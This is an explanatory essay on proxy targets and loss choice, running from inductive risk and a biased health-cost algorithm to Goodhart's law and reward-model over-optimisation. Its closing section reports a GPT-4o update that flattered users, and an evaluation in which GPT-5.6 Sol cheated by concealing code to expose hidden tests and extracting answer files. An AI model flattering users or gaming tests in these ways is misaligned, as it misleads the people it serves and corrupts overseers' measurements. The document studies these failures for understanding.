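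- For average inflation, the professionals did better at low values and a survey of consumers did better at high ones. With 129 quarters of data, none of the differences were statistically clear.
- For ten artificial forecasters of 21 world events, only three of the 45 possible pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good at every threshold.

In theory, a forecaster who uses all the available information correctly does at least as well under every consistent loss as one who uses only part of it. Real forecasts are rarely that good, so a Murphy diagram will often show that the better forecast depends on the user. The method is also harder to extend to full distributions. Ehm and colleagues point out that even for events with three possible outcomes, there doesn't seem to be a similarly simple family of scores to check.

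When the curves cross, someone still has to choose a loss. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, advise using the real costs if the decision-maker knows them. Otherwise, they advise the organiser to choose a loss and announce it in advance.

### Do losses belong in science?

The idea that experts should report probabilities and leave costs to others is central to a long dispute about scientific inference. Jerzy Neyman, who helped create the modern theory of hypothesis testing, described a test as a rule for "inductive behaviour", a way of acting that limits how often one makes mistakes. Wald went further and attached a loss to each mistake. Henry Kyburg, in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, describes Ronald Fisher as the great exception among the founders of modern statistics because he rejected decision theory as a basis for science.

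Fisher accepted that a factory inspecting its goods can estimate the costs of its errors. But he thought nobody could seriously do this in pure research, where others may use a result for purposes no one has foreseen. He also considered such costs irrelevant to the strength of the evidence.

The statistician John Tukey proposed separating decisions from conclusions in a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960. According to *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022), he worried about attempts to extend decision theory to all of statistics and wanted a theory of conclusions to complement it. A decision is a choice, based on the consequences, to act as if something were true in the present situation. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept without considering the consequences of any particular action, and keep accepting until unusually strong evidence turns up against it.

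Tukey's distinction between decisions and conclusions describes two real activities. A company can decide to launch a product on weak evidence, while a physicist needs much stronger evidence to announce a new particle. But conclusions still need a standard of evidence. A stricter standard makes scientists accept fewer false statements and miss more true ones, so someone has to judge how bad each mistake is, even without a specific use in mind.

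The philosopher Richard Rudner had already made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

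By the threshold formula, if wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the company should declare it safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99.9%. If wrongly accepting the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 80%. Philosophers now call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* traces the name to Carl Hempel.

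Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the right standard depends on the costs of error, but concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let each user decide, rather than accept hypotheses themselves. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the vaccine is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. Either accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that it is safe would then be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

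He admitted that this view had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. It also doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

Rudner had also anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including this one.

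Proper scores answer part of Rudner's objection better. Reporting a probability is an action, and a wrong report can do harm. But under a strictly proper score, a scientist's best report is the probability they hold, whatever mix of users' costs the score represents. A scientist who already has a probability can therefore report it without knowing how anyone will use it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has raised the harder problem that scientists must make many choices before they have a probability. In a 2000 article, she discussed studies of the toxic chemical dioxin in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Someone more worried about missing a hazard has a reason to classify a borderline slide as showing a tumour, and someone more worried about needless regulation has a reason not to. Either choice affects every probability calculated from the data.

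Douglas distinguishes two roles for values in science, which the philosopher Kevin Elliott (2011) also discusses. Values have a direct role when someone treats them as a reason to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they affect only how much evidence the claim needs. For example, scientists may ask for more evidence that a chemical is harmless because of the harm a mistake would cause, but they may not conclude that it's harmless because they want it to be.

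Scientists can avoid some of these choices by reporting the uncertainty behind them. Suppose the vaccine laboratory tests 100 vials and two are slightly cloudy. It could report a contamination rate of 2% if the cloudy vials count as contaminated and 0% if they don't, or give each cloudy vial a probability of contamination. But a study with 20 such yes-or-no choices has more than a million combinations, so the researchers have to make most of these choices without consulting the users.

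They can still check which choices would change a user's decision. A vet who would tolerate a contamination rate of 5% can ignore how the laboratory counted the two cloudy vials, but a doctor who would tolerate no more than 1% needs to know.

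## Targets that stand in for the outcome that matters

As with the laboratory's cloudy vials, the numbers in a dataset may not measure what the user cares about, and a better cost ratio can't solve that problem. Penalizing errors in the wrong quantity is much harder to notice than putting the wrong penalty on the right one.

The newsvendor's shop can make either mistake. Its best order was 126 units, but if it minimizes squared error, it orders the mean demand of 100. Here the mistake is the wrong penalty, and anyone with a record of past demand can find it by rescoring the orders with the right costs.

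Now suppose the shop uses the right costs but has a record only of sales, because its till doesn't count customers who found an empty shelf. If it has always stocked 100 units, recorded sales never exceed 100, and their 90% quantile is 100.

| Order | Average cost against recorded sales | Average cost against actual demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | **8** | 80 |
| 126 | 34 | **35** |

Testing on held-out data (records set aside during training) gives the same wrong answer, because the same shelf capped those sales too. In general, a model trained with squared error to predict a proxy C from information x learns the average E[C | x]. If the outcome that matters is Y, the extra squared error from using the proxy is the average of

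(E[C | x] − E[Y | x])².

The held-out test measures the distance between predictions and the proxy C, so it gives no information about the gap between C and the outcome that matters. More data only improves the estimate of E[C | x].

In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described a similar mistake in organisations as "rewarding A, while hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote professors mostly for research. Proxies like these can get worse once people aim at them (Goodhart's law), but the shop's sales figures are misleading even though nobody is gaming them.

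### Health costs as a measure of health

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access to its inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely get.

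The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The researchers took Black and White patients with the same score and compared their number of active chronic conditions and their medical spending in the year the score was supposed to predict.

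| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of risk | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Using results from other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the blood pressure gap alone implied a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference.

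The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers trained it to predict total medical spending, which it did about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked its scores against spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

Spending understated how ill Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care cost $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

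All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference in costs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble with transport, work or child care, and that some Black patients may distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. They can't separate these causes with their own data. Whatever the causes, if equally ill people generate different costs, an accurate prediction of cost will rank them differently.

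To estimate how many patients this affected, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure is probably higher than a real algorithm could achieve, because the swap used patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

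### Changing the target

The developers' choice was understandable. The programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But total cost is a questionable target even for a hospital that cares only about money, because the hospital can save only the avoidable part. These programmes mainly prevent crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

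Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table shows the share of each outcome found in the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

| Target used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
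|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models as performing similarly, which slightly overstates their similarity on total costs. But the model trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much of the avoidable costs as the one trained on total costs, and it selects nearly twice as many Black patients. This result did not require adding race to the inputs or changing the training method.

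The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the problem. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The enrolled patients had only 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. In a simulation, filling the same number of places by predicted chronic conditions raised that share to 7.6%, but the simulation ignored eligibility rules and other practical limits on enrolment.

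The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is the strongest evidence that the target caused most of the gap.

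The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count probably understates need among people with poor access to care. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones a programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing whom to help is a question about the programme's effect, and that health systems predict need instead.

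A hospital discharge algorithm shows why need and benefit have to be distinguished. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes how the algorithm predicted length of stay so that a hospital could send case managers to patients likely to leave soon and free up beds. Patients from poorer postcodes tended to have longer predicted stays, so the rule would have directed help away from them. The developers abandoned it before deployment.

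*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the cost algorithm to study how the choice of risk factors matters when the target is biased. Adding a risk factor can make the ranking worse. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker than average but spend less on care. A model that uses distance will lower their scores, while a model without it will rank them by their illnesses.

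The study also drew official attention to the wider problem. In 2023 the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a review in which Tipton, Leas and Flores searched 11,500 citations and found 58 studies that met their criteria.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have a vaguer goal than hospitals do. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the companies want to entertain users so that they see more advertisements, but that this goal doesn't determine which post to show next. The companies therefore predict things they can count, such as likes, replies and viewing time, and rank posts by those predictions.

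In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with users' own judgments. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they used a browser extension to collect the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

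The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the latest posts, in standard deviations. The researchers had registered these comparisons before collecting the data.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| User wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political posts | +0.75 |
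| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had already found that its algorithm increased engagement, with people spending more time on the site. Judged by users' stated preferences, though, it was barely better than showing the latest posts, and it did worse for political posts. These differences are small, and Milli and colleagues didn't change anyone's live feed, so their study can't show lasting effects. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

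Milli and colleagues also reranked each user's roughly 20 posts by stated preference and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced the hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

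This makes stated preference look useful as a second measure but unsuitable as the final one. Users may say they want what they think they ought to want, and a feed that follows their answers may shield them from views they would benefit from hearing. The test also drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of them chosen for engagement. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have much less data for predicting those answers.

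In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the mismatch. They asked 715 American users about their values in September and October 2024, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, while the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15. The correlation for promoted values was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

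Replies may explain part of this. Democrats mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies had a correlation of −0.07 with those values. People reply to posts to argue with them, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply could therefore bring the user more posts to be angry about. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally, and their own evidence is thin, since replies made up only 6.8% of their 961 engagement events from 149 people, or about 65 replies.

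Whether engagement is the wrong target also depends on whose interests count. For a company that earns money from advertisements, time on the site is close to the real objective, and users bear most of the harm when that time doesn't serve them. The company's interests and the users' overlap to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users.

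### Errors on the cases that get selected

A company can also measure the right outcome on the wrong cases. Suppose a firm offers to buy houses at its estimate of their value. Its errors average zero over all the houses in a city and have a standard deviation of $20,000. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value, the firm buys only the houses it has overestimated. It overpays by an average of

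$20,000 × √(2/π) ≈ $16,000.

If the firm lowers every offer by $20,000, only 16% of owners accept, and it still overpays those who do by about $10,500 on average. Real sellers are less selective, because some will take a lower price for a quick sale. If half the owners accept any offer and the rest behave as before, the average overpayment at the original offers is about $5,300. A test on all houses would show none of these losses.

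People often cite Zillow, an American property website, as an example of this. Zillow began buying and reselling houses in 2018 and announced in November 2021 that it would stop. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down its inventory of homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

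ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow said it was too hard to predict home prices about six months ahead, and that the home-buying business needed too much capital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) adds that Zillow had first blamed a labour shortage, before it became clear that it had overpaid.

Sellers plausibly contributed to Zillow's overpayment by exploiting its errors, but none of this establishes that they did. Zillow would have overpaid even for a random sample of houses if it expected prices across the market to keep rising faster than they did. It may also have bid high on purpose in order to grow. One test would compare Zillow's errors on homes whose owners accepted its offers with its errors on similar homes whose owners refused and later sold to someone else. A market-wide mistake would affect both groups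 about equally, while selection by sellers would make the errors worse on the accepted offers.

### How to audit a target

The steps below would have exposed the problem with the health-care algorithm before a hospital used it, and most need only a modest amount of new data.

1. Write down the ideal target, meaning the quantity you would predict if you could measure anything. For the hospital, it is how much a patient's health would improve in the programme. For the house buyer, it is the resale price of the homes whose owners will accept. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a version of this step, which asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

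2. List the targets you could actually use, and write beside each one what else affects it. Spending depends on access to care as well as illness. A count of chronic conditions depends on who gets a diagnosis. A reply may express interest or anger. If two candidates have different weaknesses, it is worth training a model on each and checking whether they select the same people.

3. Measure the ideal, or something much closer to it, on a sample. A hospital can't give everyone a thorough examination, but it can examine a few hundred people. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3 among patients near the threshold, about 140 patients from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one condition. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of Obermeyer's three targets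 from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The sample has to include people the current system turns down, or the hospital won't find the sick patients it has missed.

4. Compare people with equal scores, separately for each relevant group, and look hardest at scores near the threshold. A high overall correlation is not enough. If a proxy and the ideal target are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, about 40% of the people in the top 3% by the proxy are outside the top 3% by the ideal.

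5. Record who bears the difference. When the hospital used cost, the patients who lost places were sicker than some who got them, and they had no way of knowing. When the house buyer overpays, the loss appears in its own accounts within months. The hospital therefore needs to schedule regular checks, because it can't rely on complaints or losses to reveal the mistake.

Changing the target may not be enough if people's pay depends on it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting researchers for reducing Kerr's advice to the design of bonus schemes, as if measuring and paying for the right thing were enough to get it. A hospital that adopts a better score also has to give its doctors the time and places to act on it.

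## What optimisation does to an imperfect objective

The health-care algorithm used a poor proxy, but no patient was trying to raise their score. When a person or program searches for high scores, an imperfect proxy becomes less reliable, because the search tends to find cases where the proxy and the outcome that matters disagree.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The simpler version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997. The 2018 paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

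The law doesn't predict how far one can optimise a proxy before the outcome stops improving, or whether the outcome then levels off or gets worse. Both depend on what is wrong with the proxy.

### Selecting the luckiest candidate

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value averages only about 2.3.

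The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true value to expect behind a score s:

E[value | score = s] = mean value + (s − mean score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

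Here the two variances are equal, so half of the score is luck. Choosing by the proxy is still better than choosing at random, which gives an answer worth 0 on average. Searching through more answers keeps raising the true value of the chosen answer on average, although the gap between its score and its true value grows.

This depends on the error having thin tails. Suppose the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar near the middle (half of the errors are smaller than 1) but produces enormous errors far more often.

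| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy errors, the true value of the selected answer peaks at about 0.45 with six candidates, then falls back towards zero as more are added. With 1,000 candidates, the selected answer is almost always chosen because of one huge error, so it is no better than an answer picked at random.

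El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form that applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The Cauchy column is an example of the weak form, because its errors are independent of the true values and so the winner is never worse on average than a random answer.

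### Using up what the objective leaves out

Even without noise, optimisation can do harm if the objective omits something that competes for the same resources. Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between two activities, and the true value of spending a hours on the first and b on the second is √a + √b. The objective counts only a. The person starts with a = 2 and b = 5, leaving three hours unused.

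| Hours on a (the objective) | Hours on b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | **4.47** |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, optimising a uses up spare hours and the true value rises. After that, every hour added to a is taken from b. The first such hour lowers the true value by only 0.02, but the last lowers it by 0.84 and leaves the person worse off than at the start. The objective rises steadily from 2 to 10 throughout, so anyone who watches only the objective will miss the decline.

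*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a resource limit prevents them from all growing forever. A robot gets an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it raises the value of that objective as far as the limit allows. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, as b does in the table.

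Their main theorem shows how bad the result can get. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable, typically because each attribute has diminishing returns. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings the person down to that level or below, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

In the hours example, b can't fall below zero, so the true value can't fall below 3.16. If the true value were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

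The theorem assumes that the robot optimises all the way, so it doesn't predict when the harm begins or rule out large benefits before then. The result also doesn't apply if the unmentioned attributes don't compete with the mentioned ones. For example, a thermostat program that ignores wall colour won't change it, because repainting doesn't affect the temperature.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a small reward for reaching a stepping stone towards the real goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait more than 100 steps for another chance, so pursuing the goal earns less than 1 per step on average. If the proxy adds a reward of 5 for every step at the stepping stone, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal, because the agent can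 collect the smaller reward at every step.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted such failures into four kinds in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them, and Gao and colleagues use the length of a language model's answers to illustrate several of them.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting on it also selects for luck. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones.
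- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so beyond it. Longer answers may be better up to a page, and a model trained to write longer ones may then write ten pages.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy on purpose, as the rat catchers did.

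If the errors are normally distributed, regressional failure alone makes the true outcome fall short of the proxy score, but the outcome keeps improving as the score rises. So if the true outcome gets worse as the proxy improves, either the errors have heavy tails or one of the other three kinds of failure is present. Gao and colleagues classify omitted attributes as extremal failure.

### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

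Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need in order to be completely safe. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

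J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, it is possible to do better on the proxy by switching from π to π′ and do worse in reality.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because it treats some unequal plans as equal but never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

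This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. For a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and is not the same for every policy.

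The first result is much weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts any reversal, no matter how small or how unlikely to be found. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that these matter less, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

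*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Going to ten hours of a is hacking, because it lowers the true reward from its starting value of 3.65 to 3.16. Stopping at nine hours is worse than stopping at five, but it isn't hacking, because the definition doesn't count a policy that merely misses a possible improvement.

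### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train language models on a learned proxy for human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Measuring over-optimisation here is expensive because people have to keep judging the new answers.

Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

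They optimised with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original model using the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

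With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α / (2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Using 60,000 candidates would lower it only to 1.16. Over-optimisation is mild with best-of-n because it moves away from the original model slowly, whereas reinforcement learning can move much further from it.

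Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so this was a real prediction. There is good evidence for the general shape. They interpret the shortfall in α mostly as selection on noise and β mostly as extremal failure, which is plausible, but their experiments didn't separate the two effects.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

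The biggest limitation is the gold model, which can't capture the difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they would want on reflection. It may also share faults with the proxies, since both are language models. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later work on reward models

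Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred replaces the gold score. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

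A reward model that does better in validation may lose its advantage under optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat models that give only an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train a language model. Validation measures accuracy on ordinary answers, which is a proxy for accuracy on the answers that optimisation will produce.

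Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale to test how much the number of comparisons matters, an effect Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach.

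They also proved an upper bound for a simplified version of the problem, in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, then

gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. As the number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, √log M increases by only 40%. The winner's true value grew in the same way in this section's first table, where a hundred times as many candidate answers only doubled it.

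In the experiments with the smallest proxy, a linear function of √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a linear function of log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. The tests on the larger proxies favoured √log M. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly throughout. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to the labels to reverse a third of them.

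These results strengthen the case that more comparisons bring only slow progress, but they again involve no human labels. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model on the proxy, so their experiments don't show what longer training would do.

### Two cases from models in use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting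 sycophancy.

A harmless-looking signal can lead training to encourage flattery if it is given enough weight. Suppose flattery lowers the primary signal by 2 points and raises user ratings by 3. If ratings have 10% of the weight, flattery changes the total by 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, so training discourages it. Once ratings have more than 40% of the weight, training encourages it, although neither signal has changed.

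OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its standard tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The trial with users was a poor check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded. The shop's test of its orders on held-out sales records had the same flaw. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account is candid and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and it doesn't report how much of the sycophancy each change caused.

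The second case concerns a test instead of a product. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

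The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

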